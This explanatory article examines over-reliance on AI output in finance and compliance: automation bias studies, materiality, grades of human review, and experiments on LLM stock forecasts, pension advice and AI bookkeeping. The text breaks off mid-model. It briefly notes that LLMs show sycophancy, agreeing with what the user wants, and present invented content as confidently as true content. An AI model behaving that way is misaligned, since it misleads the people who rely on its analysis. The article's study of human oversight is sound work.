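# Over-reliance on AI judgement in finance and compliance, and how human review should scale with materiality

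## Over-reliance, materiality and human review: the basic ideas

Over-reliance on AI means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, or failing to check it despite having the reason and means to do so. It has become a practical problem in finance and compliance because staff now receive forecasts, summaries and recommendations from generative AI, mainly large language models (LLMs). Generative AI produces text, figures or analysis on request. The usual safeguard is human review. Review takes time, so a firm has to decide how much each output gets. A common answer is to increase review with materiality, which is roughly how much a wrong decision could cost.

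Suppose a mid-sized manufacturer wants to borrow £4 million from a bank. An LLM has turned three years of accounts, a management presentation and some press coverage into a six-page credit memo that ends with a recommendation to lend. The memo reads well. The bank's credit analyst can sign it, check a few figures against the accounts, trace every figure, or put the memo aside and form her own view of the borrower first. Signing takes five minutes. Forming her own view might take a day, which would use up the time the software was meant to save.

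Suppose she signs without opening the accounts, and the memo happens to be right. She has still over-relied, because she had the accounts to hand and £4 million was at stake. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar definition, which covers both adopting a wrong output and delegating to a system when one should not. It also separates trust, which is a state of mind, from reliance, which is something a person does. People who are short of time rely on tools they half distrust.

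People can also rely on AI too little. An analyst who discards every AI-written memo, or redoes each one from scratch, loses the benefit of the tool. Psychologists call reluctance to take advice from such systems "algorithm aversion", and it can develop after someone sees a system make a mistake. A rule to check everything also reduces the tool's benefit.

Most British financial firms now face some version of the analyst's choice. The latest official survey is the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that 86% of the 196 responding firms use AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. Generative AI accounts for 56% of the AI systems they reported. About 80% of firms have deployed AI agents, systems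 that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and limited human supervision, but only 2% have deployed agents with broad autonomy. In most cases the agent recommends, and a person decides and acts. These figures describe only the firms that answered, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the respondents and questions changed between surveys and that the findings on agents rest on 105 full responses. In Hong Kong, HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%* reports that 86% of the financial institutions in a 2026 survey use or plan to use generative AI for regulatory compliance, most often for preventing financial crime and for regulatory monitoring.

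When an AI recommends and a person decides, the process is only as safe as the person's checking. Psychologists were measuring how well people check automated advice long before LLMs existed.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over contrary information or one's own checking. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring, quotes the formal definition by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who described it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. For example, the memo puts the manufacturer's net debt at 2.1 times its earnings, and the analyst takes that figure to the credit committee even though the accounts in her own folder show 3.4 times. An omission error is missing a problem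 because the system did not flag it. If the memo leaves out a lawsuit disclosed in a note to the accounts, the analyst may never look for it, because nothing in the memo prompts her to.

The psychologist Linda Skitka ran the classic experiment with Mosier and with Mark Burdick of the US space agency NASA. *Automation*, her report to NASA, describes how 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. A joystick task took most of their attention, but they also had to watch a set of gauges and a map, and press the right button whenever, say, a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events in all. Half the students also had an on-screen aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters warned them that the aid could fail, and told them that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six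 others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. Students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, about 65%, while the gauge or map that contradicted them was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

Excessive trust does not explain this very well. The aid was right 94% of the time, but the students afterwards put its reliability at about 82%, so they followed it even though they underrated it. Those who made more errors tended to agree that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map. This fits the distinction between trust and reliance, since they had delegated the task to the aid regardless of how reliable they thought it was.

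The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for the others. By Skitka's averages, students with the aid got about 11 more right on the 88 events where it worked properly, and about six fewer right on the 12 where it failed. If all mistakes are equally serious, the aid is clearly worth having. But its advantage disappears if a mistake on one of the 12 is about 1.8 times as serious as a mistake on one of the 88. Missing a button in the simulator had no consequences, whereas the losses from a mistake in a bank vary enormously from one decision to the next, so it makes no sense to check every decision equally.

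Decision aids have mixed effects in medicine too. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review focused on health care, notes that most studies find the aids improve overall performance, but that the new errors they introduce often go unrecognised. In its pooled estimate, wrong advice raised the risk of a commission error by 26% compared with having no aid.

Professionals do at most somewhat better than students taking part for course credit. Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a related test in which trained pilots received a false engine-fire message during a simulated flight. The experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, though they wrote in a questionnaire afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

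A study of radiologists gives a cleaner estimate of how much experience helps. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters had written the suggestions themselves to imitate predictive AI, the kind that outputs a score or a classification. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A hospital would probably soon stop using a real product with that error rate, so the percentages do not carry over to practice. The drop in both groups is consistent with Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich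 Manzey's 2010 review of the whole field, which concluded that novices, experts and teams all show the bias.

### What may be different about generative AI

Skitka's aid announced only three types of event, and a student could verify any announcement by glancing at the right part of the screen. The credit memo covers more and is harder to check.

One difference is the prose. Ibrahim and colleagues list features of LLM output that readers normally take as signs of competence, such as citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing, and note that models present invented content as fluently and confidently as true content. Current models are also poor at indicating when they are unsure. In the analyst's memo, a revenue figure copied correctly from the accounts and a contract renewal that never happened would look alike. A junior colleague who had not found out about the contract would be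 more likely to write something vague, which a practised reader would notice.

A model that covers many subjects makes this worse, because it writes about tax, the chemicals market and lease accounting in the same tone, though it may be reliable on only some of them. A fraud-detection model, by contrast, produces output only about fraud.

Errors in an LLM's written work are also harder to measure than errors in a predictive model's scores. When a predictive model gives a transaction a fraud score, someone can later compare the score with what happened. A six-page memo from an LLM contains dozens of separate claims, most of them right, some arguable and perhaps two wrong, so there is no single answer to whether the memo is correct. LLMs are also prone to sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, so an analyst who asks for the case for lending will tend to get one.

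The most important factor for review is how much work verification takes. Some errors can be found only by redoing the work. For example, a reviewer has to read a 90-page loan agreement to know whether a summary has left out an important clause, so the summary saves no time. This seems the strongest reason to expect omission errors especially to be a problem with generative AI.

*Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but adds that none of the studies it identified had tested this directly. There is better evidence that LLM users show the bias at all. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians deferred to an LLM in their diagnostic reasoning even when it was wrong. The bias therefore carries over to generative AI, but it is still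 unknown whether it is stronger there than with a cockpit aid or a mammogram classifier. The older results on those tools are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size.

### Materiality, from accounts to decisions

When it is too expensive to check everything but reckless to check nothing, someone has to decide which errors matter. Accountants have long used materiality to do this, because no large company's accounts are free of small mistakes. An item is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable person relying on the accounts would consider it important. The US Supreme Court's version refers to a reasonable investor and requires the item to significantly alter the "total mix" of available information.

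In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had no objection to a 5% rule of thumb as a first step in assessing materiality, but held that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". They gave the example of a company whose misstatements together inflate net income by 4%, with no single item misstated by more than 5%. The staff held that management and the auditor could not assume from these percentages alone that nothing needed correcting.

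This is because a small misstatement can have a large consequence. The staff's examples include misstatements that turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' expectations, trigger a management bonus or conceal an unlawful transaction. They also include misstatements that affect compliance with loan covenants, which applies directly to the credit memo. Suppose the manufacturer's existing loan requires profits of at least 3.0 times its interest bill, and the memo gives 3.05 when the true figure is 2.95. The error is about 3%, but it makes a borrower in breach of its covenant appear to comply.

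Small errors also add up. The SEC staff wanted companies to consider each misstatement separately and then all of them together, and warned that errors too small to matter in one year can become material when they recur over several. If revenue is materially overstated, the accounts are still materially misstated even when expenses are overstated by the same amount. Considering errors together matters even more with AI, because one flaw in a model or prompt can recur in every output. If a bank sends 20,000 AI-drafted letters and each misstates a fee by £3, a reviewer who judges each letter separately will pass them all, and the bank will have misquoted fees by a total of £60,000 and perhaps broken a disclosure rule 20,000 times.

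The experts in Thomson Reuters' *No need to change SEC guidance on materiality* (2024) think the bulletin has held up well, though one of them, the former SEC chief accountant Lynn Turner, was its architect. It has limits as a model for AI, since it gives staff views rather than a Commission rule, and its text in the Federal Register (1999) disclaims any intention to settle what materiality means in other contexts. Another limit is that companies have used judgement to excuse large errors, when the SEC staff wanted it to catch small ones that matter. Accounting researchers who read managers' own materiality analyses found that in most cases the managers judged an error immaterial although it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin. A bank that lets business units rate the materiality of their own AI tools should expect them to underrate it in a similar way.

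Applying materiality to decisions instead of accounts requires one change. An auditor usually judges a misstatement that somebody has already found. Whoever plans the review of AI output has to judge beforehand what would follow if the output were wrong, without knowing whether it contains an error. Decision materiality is therefore how much harm or loss one wrong decision could cause, including how hard it would be to reverse. Reversibility matters because a bank can correct an internal draft the next day but may never recover a payment to a fraudster. The harm may also fall on someone other than an investor, such as an applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses.

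Asking the same question about a whole AI application gives its use-case materiality, the level at which bank supervisors usually work. This can differ from the materiality of an individual output. For example, a tool that summarises meetings may seem low-risk, but if it omits a condition from the credit committee's minutes, somebody could release the money before the condition is met. In the British survey, systems from outside suppliers made up 39% of all reported AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated as high in materiality. Firms often know little about how a supplier's model works, so checking its output is one of the few safeguards fully under their control.

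### Grades of human review

Review intensity is how much independent human checking an output gets. Most review falls into four grades, though firms name them differently. From least to most intensive, they are sampling, approval, checking against sources, and an independent second judgement. More intensive review raises the detection rate, which is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer catches.

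With sampling, most outputs go out unread and a reviewer examines a few afterwards. This is a good way to learn how often a system fails, but it does little to protect any particular decision. Suppose a bank produces 1,000 memos a year, 20 of which contain a serious error, and it checks 50 at random. The sample has roughly a 64% chance of including at least one of the 20. On average it includes one, and the other 19 go through. Sampling works better against a repeated flaw, like the misquoted fee, because almost any sample will contain it.

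Approval means that a person reads each output and signs it before anyone acts on it. It looks much stricter than sampling, but the reviewer sees only the output, so she catches what looks wrong, and fluent text seldom looks wrong. Skitka's second experiment suggests that simple measures do little to strengthen this grade of review. She had 144 students work the simulator alone or in pairs. Some saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, and some were trained to verify every instruction. The prompt, the training and the second crew member all failed to reduce either commission or omission errors. Only explicit teaching about these two kinds of error helped. It reduced commission errors to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but left omission errors where they were. The students had seconds to respond, and the co-pilot also had arithmetic problems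 to solve, so a credit analyst with an afternoon should do better. But a second signature from someone who has read the same memo under the same time pressure looks like weak protection.

In checking against sources, the reviewer goes from the output to the underlying evidence. She finds the 2.1 in the memo, for example, then opens the accounts and sees 3.4. This is the natural remedy for commission errors, provided that she actually compares the two. Later experiments with automated aids suggest that some people follow wrong advice because they stop cross-checking, some because they see the contradiction but discount it, and some because they look at the contradicting figure without taking it in. A log showing that the analyst opened the accounts is therefore weak evidence of a proper check. This grade of review can also miss omissions. A reviewer who works through the memo line by line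 checks only what it contains, so she will find the undisclosed lawsuit only if she also reads the accounts independently of the memo.

In an independent second judgement, the reviewer works from the original documents and reaches a view before seeing the AI's recommendation, then compares the two. This is the only grade of review designed to catch both kinds of error, and it takes nearly as much work as having no AI at all. The reviewer can easily lose her independence by glancing at the memo first or, arguably, by asking the same LLM for a second opinion. She also needs authority, because her dissent has no effect if the loan proceeds regardless. American bank supervisors call the full requirement "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to change the outcome.

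Different parts of the same document can get different levels of review. For the £4 million loan, the analyst might form her own view of whether the manufacturer can repay before she reads the recommendation, trace the covenant figures to the accounts, and only occasionally spot-check the page on the company's history. How much time each part deserves depends on the size of the possible loss, the chance that the AI is wrong, and how much the extra work would improve the chance of catching an error. A firm can quantify all three.

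## Two experiments on AI investment forecasts and advice

Share prices are convenient for studying reliance on AI because researchers can check a one-month forecast after a month, whereas a bad loan can take years to show. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk in a Princeton webinar series, reports that 57% of investors research stocks with AI and that about a third of those use it to make the final decision to buy or sell.

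In the first experiment, executives forecast a share price with help from ChatGPT. In the second, pension savers revised their portfolios after seeing an LLM's recommended allocation.

### Executives forecasting Nvidia's share price

The *Harvard Business Review* published the first experiment in July 2025. *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports nearly 300 participants, all managers and executives, while *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025), a trade-press account, reports over 300. The researchers showed everyone a recent share price chart for Nvidia, a chipmaker whose shares had soared with demand for AI, and asked for a private forecast of the price one month ahead. They then randomly assigned participants either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT, and instructed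 the ChatGPT users not to talk to one another. Afterwards, everyone submitted a revised forecast.

Both groups started from similar forecasts. Those who consulted ChatGPT raised theirs by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to each other lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' revised forecasts were less accurate than their first ones, and the discussion groups' revised forecasts were more accurate. Çelebi doesn't say how much the errors changed, or give the date or Nvidia's price at the time, so $5.11 could be a large revision or a small one.

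The researchers treated forecasts with decimals as a sign of overconfidence. ChatGPT users became more likely to give them, and people in discussions less likely. The measure is indirect, because someone who copies $137.42 from a chatbot may be no surer than before, and someone who has just heard four different guesses will probably pick a round number.

Parra-Moyano and colleagues offer five explanations for the gap. ChatGPT had no live market data and relied on Nvidia's past rise, so it probably encouraged people to expect more of the same. Its detailed, confident answers impressed many executives, who gave them more weight than their own judgement, which is consistent with automation bias. Access to a sophisticated tool may also have given them an illusion of knowledge. ChatGPT has no equivalent of the unease people feel when they see a price that has risen almost vertically. People in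 a group did not want to look naive in front of each other, which made their forecasts less extreme. All five explanations are plausible, but the experiment could not separate them because the ChatGPT users differed from the others in all five respects.

Because the researchers assigned people at random, the $7.31 gap between the two revisions is good evidence that consulting ChatGPT led to higher forecasts than talking to peers did. It is weaker evidence about the effect of ChatGPT on its own, because no group was given the same time to reconsider alone. Such a group might also have raised its forecasts, or lowered them. Discussion can also improve forecasts without AI, since people who hear several guesses tend to move toward the middle, and individual errors partly cancel out.

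The accuracy result is more fragile because the study had about 300 forecasters but only one stock and one month, so every forecast was compared with the same price. If F is the average first forecast, the ChatGPT group averaged F + $5.11 after the consultations and the discussion group averaged F − $2.20, which puts the midpoint at about F + $1.46. If Nvidia had ended the month above that midpoint, the ChatGPT group's average would have been closer to the actual price, even if everyone had behaved the same way.

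The executives saw only a chart of Nvidia's rising share price, so the experiment cannot show whether the tool is always optimistic or follows recent price trends. A tool that extends trends will raise forecasts for a share that has soared, but it could lower them for one that has slumped. Distinguishing the two explanations requires forecasts for many stocks in many months, taken directly from the tool.

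### Biases in the models' own forecasts

Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, ran that test on GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. They picked 500 combinations of a stock and a month between 1926 and 2023, gave the model up to ten years of monthly returns without naming the company, and asked for the next month's return. GPT-4o's average forecast was 2.0%. The returns in the prompts averaged 1.38% a month, and the stocks then returned 1.12%. Compounded over a year, the forecast comes to about 27% and the average return in the prompts to about 18%.

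The forecasts differ from the historical average by a statistically significant amount. Their difference from the shares' actual returns is not significant in this small sample (p = 0.11), though Chen and colleagues report that it was highly significant in earlier runs with 10,000 prompts. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024), an earlier version of the paper that used GPT-4 and about 10,000 cases, the average forecast was 2.2%.

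They also asked GPT-4o for the average monthly return over the next ten years, and the forecasts averaged 4.11%. At that rate, £1,000 would grow to about £126,000 in ten years. Any analyst would reject that forecast. She is more likely to accept the one-month forecast of 2.0%, because it looks reasonable.

GPT-4o's forecasts also extend recent trends. A second test used 1,283 contests from Forcerank, a website where people ranked ten stocks by how well they expected each to do over the following week. GPT-4o ranked the same stocks after receiving twelve weeks of their returns without their names. Its rankings put more than ten times as much weight on the latest week as on the week before, compared with about three times for the human contestants. Over such short periods, shares that have just risen tend to fall back a little, so both GPT-4o and the contestants extrapolated in the wrong direction.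 The stocks that GPT-4o ranked higher because of their past returns tended to do worse the next week.

The extrapolation does not seem to come from memorised share prices, because it was about as strong in simulated contests from 2024, after the model's training data ended. The results also barely changed when Chen and colleagues relabelled the same share returns as quarterly changes in cash flow. An LLM given a borrower's accounts with three good quarters may therefore project a fourth, although the study did not test real cash flows.

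The format of the data matters even more. Using the same 500 cases, the researchers supplied the last twelve months as an image, either a line chart of prices or a bar chart of returns. The forecasts fell below the historical average with price charts and rose above it with return charts. The difference was 1.76 percentage points a month, nearly three times the optimism in the main test. People's forecasts also depend on the type of chart, but in the opposite direction. This suggests that an analyst could easily check a forecast by submitting the same history in a second format. If the forecast changes a lot, she can learn little about the company from it.

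These results do not show that people forecast better. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a range that should contain the actual return 80% of the time, and it did so 69% of the time. In an earlier survey of chief financial officers, the equivalent figure was 36%, although they were forecasting the whole market, not single stocks. A simple range taken straight from the historical returns in the prompt would still have done better than GPT-4o, containing the actual return 78% of the time.

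Better instructions fix only part of the problem. GPT-4o can list investors' biases when asked, including extrapolation, but telling it to avoid human biases had little effect. The best prompt, which summarised research on why investors extrapolate, cut the weight on the latest month by about a third, from 9.17 to 6.21, in forecasts of the whole US market.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but Chen and colleagues found similar extrapolation when they repeated the market forecasts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o1-preview. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, found it again in Qwen3-32B, a model that anyone can download and modify. For every extra percentage point that a share had gained in the latest month, the model's forecast for the next month was 0.39 points higher. The researchers then trained the model further on past returns paired with what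 happened next, and tested it on later years. The figure changed to −0.12, which matches the tendency of shares to fall back after a gain. The training cost a few hundred dollars, so a bank that runs its own model could afford it, but a bank that rents a closed model may not be able to do it.

The evidence for the newest models is less direct. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 look up prices, indicators and news before forecasting returns over periods from one day to about six months. The models predicted a gain in 69% to 70% of cases, but 51% of the shares rose. This is weaker evidence of optimism than it looks, because shares rise on average, so a sensible forecaster who reports an expected return could predict a small gain for nearly every share. The comparison of averages by Chen and colleagues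 is a better test, but nobody seems to have run it on these models.

Guo and colleagues also compared the models with a simple momentum rule. For the latest test period, March to June 2026, the rule scored 42 on a 100-point scale that rewards getting both the direction and the size of a move right, and the three models scored between 28 and 39. The researchers kept only cases where the evidence available beforehand supported what later happened, which raised every method's score. The results also show that following a trend is not always a mistake. Whether it is depends on the period and the market, so an analyst who knows only that "LLMs extrapolate" cannot correct a forecast by lowering it.

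These findings make the first of the five explanations for the Nvidia result more credible. A model that extends trends and tends towards optimism would probably have produced high forecasts for a share that had soared. However, an executive who uploaded the price chart might have received a more cautious answer than one who typed in a question. The findings do not show how much such a forecast influences the person who reads it.

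### Pension savers and pass-through

Measuring that requires knowing exactly what advice each person received. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore used two fixed recommendations in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*. They recruited 400 employed South Koreans aged 35 to 55 with workplace pensions in which the saver chooses the investments and bears the risk. Each participant divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, using a table of past returns, risk grades and volatility. The researchers then showed participants a recommended allocation, told them an AI system had produced it, and let them revise their own.

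From the same product table, GPT-4 Turbo recommended an aggressive portfolio, with 60% of the balance in high-risk products and half of that in a single product. GPT-4o recommended a conservative portfolio, with 20% in high-risk products and 40% in the two safest. The researchers ran the prompt 100 times on each model and used its most common answer, which came up 32 times for GPT-4 Turbo and 16 times for GPT-4o. A saver who asked either model once would probably have received a different portfolio from the one the researchers used.

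Half of the people who got each recommendation also saw a short paragraph explaining it. This made four groups of 100, which received either aggressive or conservative advice, with or without an explanation. This 2×2 design let the researchers use all 400 people to estimate both the effect of the advice and, separately, the effect of the explanation.

Their main measure is pass-through, the share of the difference between the two recommendations that reappears as a difference between people's final portfolios. If everyone had copied the advice, pass-through would be 100%. If everyone had ignored it, it would be zero. To calculate it, Choi and colleagues turn each portfolio into a single number, its position on a line between the two recommendations. If C is the conservative recommendation, A the aggressive one and p a saver's portfolio, each written as a list of eleven weights, the position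 is

a(p) = (A − C) · (p − C) / |A − C|²

The dot means multiplying the two lists' entries for each investment product and adding up the results, and |A − C|² is A − C dotted with itself. The conservative recommendation scores 0, the aggressive one scores 1, and a portfolio halfway between them scores 0.5. Scores can fall outside this range. Someone who put everything in the safest product would score about −0.44.

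Savers given aggressive advice ended 0.368 further along the line than savers given conservative advice, after adjusting for where they started. Pass-through was therefore about 37%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 43%. The table shows the same comparison in more familiar terms, as the aggressive group's result minus the conservative group's.

| Feature of the portfolio | Difference between recommendations | Difference in final portfolios | Pass-through |
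|---|---|---|---|
| Expected annual return | 3.12 points | 1.22 points | 39% |
| Volatility | 6.26 points | 2.15 points | 34% |
| Share in high-risk products | 40 points | 13.7 points | 34% |
| Share in the two safest products | −20 points | −7.7 points | 39% |
| Number of products held | −3 | −0.8 | 28% |

On a balance of 100 million won, receiving one model's answer instead of the other's led people to put about 13.7 million won more into high-risk products. This raised both their risk and their expected return, but the researchers detected no difference in the Sharpe ratio, the return earned per unit of risk.

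Most savers neither copied the advice nor ignored it, so the 37% average does not simply reflect a split between those two groups. About 81% revised their portfolios. Of those who did, 95% moved toward the recommendation they had received, and on average they went about half of the way. If people who changed nothing count as zero, the average saver went 41% of the way.

As in the Nvidia experiment, everyone received advice or company of some kind. That matters less here because measuring pass-through means comparing two pieces of advice, which does not require a group without any. The researchers also checked that people were not simply rebalancing in a direction they would have chosen anyway. Each saver's portfolio changes followed the recommendation they had seen and were unrelated to the other one. The design cannot show whether AI advice left anyone better off than no advice.

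It also measures reliance, which is not necessarily over-reliance. Neither recommendation was wrong, since a cautious saver and a bold one can reasonably want different portfolios, and moving partway toward a second opinion is often sensible. Some savers may even have relied too little on the advice. When asked, 27% said that their original portfolio offered both a higher return and lower risk than the recommendation, but this was true for only 3%. The mistaken savers moved about 14% of the way to the recommendation, compared with 26% for the others. However, they answered the question after revising their portfolios, so some may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

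The savers were not finance professionals, and the pension balance was imaginary, although the researchers paid a small bonus of up to 30,000 won based on a simulation of the chosen portfolio. A credit analyst's greater expertise should help her resist poor advice, but she also has a queue of other files to get through. The 37% is therefore a poor forecast of what bank staff would do. The tendency to move partway toward the advice is probably more general, since Choi and colleagues cite older research that shows the same response to advice from other people.

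When a decision depends on a threshold, partly relying on a wrong AI figure can do as much damage as accepting it in full. A pension portfolio can move 40% of the way toward a recommendation, but a loan is either approved or refused. Suppose the bank lends to the manufacturer only if it puts the chance of default below 3.5%. The analyst's own estimate is 4%, and the AI memo gives 1.5%. If she moves 40% of the way toward the memo, she arrives at 3% and approves the loan, as she would have if she had accepted the memo's figure.

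### Explanations and tone

The pension experiment offers little support for the idea that AI explanations reduce over-reliance by helping readers notice weak reasoning. Pass-through was 32% among savers who saw only the numbers and 41% among those who also read the explanation. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.179), and the standard errors imply a range from about 4 percentage points lower to 22 points higher with the explanation. The explanation may have had no effect, or it may have made people follow the advice noticeably more, but it is unlikely to have reduced reliance by much.

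The content of the explanation may be the reason. It described in general terms how the portfolio balanced higher-return products against more stable ones, and why some products got little or nothing. It gave savers no quick way to test whether the portfolio suited them. To do that, they would have had to work out its return and risk from the table, which was most of the original task.

This suggests that an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes checking the work faster than redoing it. If checking a recommendation takes almost as long as starting again, a busy person will usually accept it, and a fluent explanation makes her more comfortable doing so. Neither experiment tested this, but it fits the pension result and is easy to apply. A credit analyst has nothing to check in "Leverage is moderate for the sector", but she can check "Net debt is 2.1 times earnings, from note 18 on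 page 47" in a minute, and when she finds 3.4 times in the accounts she knows that the memo is wrong. Two lines showing the pension savers the return and risk of their own portfolio and of the recommended one would have let the 27% test their belief quickly.

Even a quick check requires a reader who knows what to look for. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain its market forecasts, it mostly cited recent positive returns as a sign of further growth. A reader who knows that past returns are a poor guide could see the flaw in that explanation and reject the forecast in seconds. Investors who make the same assumption as the model would find the argument convincing, and the Forcerank contests suggest that many do.

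Style also affects how readers judge advice, even when the content is the same. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) showed 285 American adults personal finance advice in three styles: that of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community. The facts, figures, main reasoning and recommendation were the same in all three. Separately, the researchers gave some participants the correct source label, some no label and some a false one. Style had broader and more consistent effects than labels on how people judged the message and its safety. An expert label mainly made the source seem more knowledgeable. When participants ranked the styles without labels, they still liked the planner's best.

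An LLM can write like a certified planner or a senior credit officer when prompted. If readers respond more to the style than to the label, a notice that AI wrote a memo will probably do little to offset the effect of its professional prose.

The size of the effect is uncertain, however. Style, label and type of decision together explained only about 10% to 15% of the variation in people's ratings of quality, trust and willingness to follow the advice. Adding people's other ratings, including trust, raised the figure for willingness to 83%, but that mostly shows that people who say they trust advice also say they would follow it. Kapadia and colleagues asked about intentions and did not observe any decisions. They also wrote the planner's version by hand after generating the AI one, so some of the preference may have been for better writing.

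A bank could act on this without knowing how large the effect is. It could ask its LLM for a plain list of claims, each with a page reference, and show the reviewer that list without the persuasive prose. This would take very little work, remove one possible source of unearned confidence, and make the figures quicker to trace. The reviewer would still have to read the accounts for anything the list omits.

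## Accountants and consultants working with generative AI

An analyst reading a credit memo has to guess which claims are likely to be wrong. Some bookkeeping software helps reviewers by attaching a confidence score to each entry it proposes. *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2025) examines how accountants use such software, combining a survey of 277 accountants with records of hundreds of thousands of transactions at 79 small and mid-sized firms.

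### Bookkeeping with confidence scores

The software uses generative AI to turn a business's transactions into journal entries, the individual records that make up its accounts. Choi and Xie, in *Generative AI in Financial Reporting*, list its main tasks as classifying transactions, recording accruals (costs or income that belong to a month in which no cash moved) and reconciling accounts. If a client pays £1,200 for a year of design software, for example, the system has to classify the payment as a subscription and record only £100 of it as a cost for this month. The accountant sees the proposed entry and its score, then accepts or changes the entry.

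AI users reported or showed clear gains in speed. Choi and Xie associate AI with a 55% increase in weekly client support and with a shift of about 8.5% of accountants' time, or nearly three and a half hours in a 40-hour week, from data entry to work such as quality checks and talking to clients. Firms also closed their monthly books 7.5 days sooner, and their general ledgers became 12% more granular, breaking down income and spending in more detail.

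Choi and Xie treat the last two results as improvements in reporting quality, and managers can make better decisions with detailed accounts that arrive a week earlier. But neither result measures errors. If the software puts the whole £1,200 into this month under "design software subscriptions", the ledger is wrong, even though it is prompt and detailed. The results don't give a detection rate, because that would require someone to recheck the entries that the accountants accepted.

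PYMNTS's *Does Gen AI in Accounting Live up to the Hype?* describes the confidence scores as showing how certain the system was about a transaction's classification. When the score was low, experienced accountants stepped in more often, while less experienced ones sometimes over-relied on the software and accepted the entry anyway. Less experienced accountants may also "under-utilize the AI's suggestions", according to the researchers quoted by CFO Dive. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that junior staff gained less from the tool as a result.

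One likely reason is that a low score indicates that an entry may be wrong but not what the right entry is. A senior accountant who sees a doubtful £1,200 payment knows to look for the contract and spread the cost, but a junior one may be no better than the software at working out the right entry. If so, telling juniors to pay more attention to the scores would help less than giving them someone to ask. MIT Sloan raises the related question of how managers should prepare for a generation of accountants who have never worked without AI.

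Even a reviewer who follows the confidence scores perfectly will miss the errors that the system makes confidently. Suppose a firm processes 10,000 entries a month. The software is confident about 9,000 of them, of which 1% are wrong, and unsure about the other 1,000, of which 20% are wrong. An accountant who checks only the doubtful entries will review a tenth of the total and find 200 errors, or 69%, but miss the other 90. The score also measures only how likely an error is, not how much it would cost, so a doubtful £12 taxi fare can wait but a £400,000 entry is worth checking whatever its score.

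It is less clear how much of the speed and quality gains the AI caused. Accounting firms chose whether to adopt it, and firms that adopt new software early may also be growing faster or have better managers. The survey has a similar selection problem. *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI* (2025), a blog post on the paper, notes that nine respondents worked for the company that sells the software and nearly all the others were its users. The sample therefore probably includes few people who tried the product and gave it up. Even so, 62% of accountants worried about errors. The gap between senior and junior staff may partly reflect the clients they handle.

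The software reached firms at different times, so researchers can compare a firm's results before and after with those of firms still waiting. This comparison helps, but it can still be biased if firms adopted the software when they were about to expand. Choi and Xie acknowledge this in their trial registration, where they plan an experiment that would assign about 300 accountants to work with or without AI. Their paper includes only a preliminary analysis of a pilot, so for now the results on confidence scores are best read as describing what accountants do.

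### Why better AI can lead to less checking

A reviewer has reason to check an AI's output when its confidence score is low, but a good track record gives her reason not to. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper on recruiters, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, examines the consequences. The paper, which used predictive AI and predates ChatGPT, starts with a simple model of someone deciding whether an applicant is good enough.

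The AI gives each applicant a signal s between 0 and 1, where a high value suggests a good candidate. Its precision is a number a, and p is the share of applicants who are good. After seeing the signal, the reviewer puts the chance that the applicant is good at

P(good | s) = p·s^(a−1) / [p·s^(a−1) + (1 − p)·(1 − s)^(a−1)]

She can then either choose the more likely answer or investigate. Investigating always gives the right answer but costs her C, where a correct decision is worth 1. It is therefore worthwhile only when P lies between C and 1 − C, meaning that the chance that the AI has misled her is greater than C.

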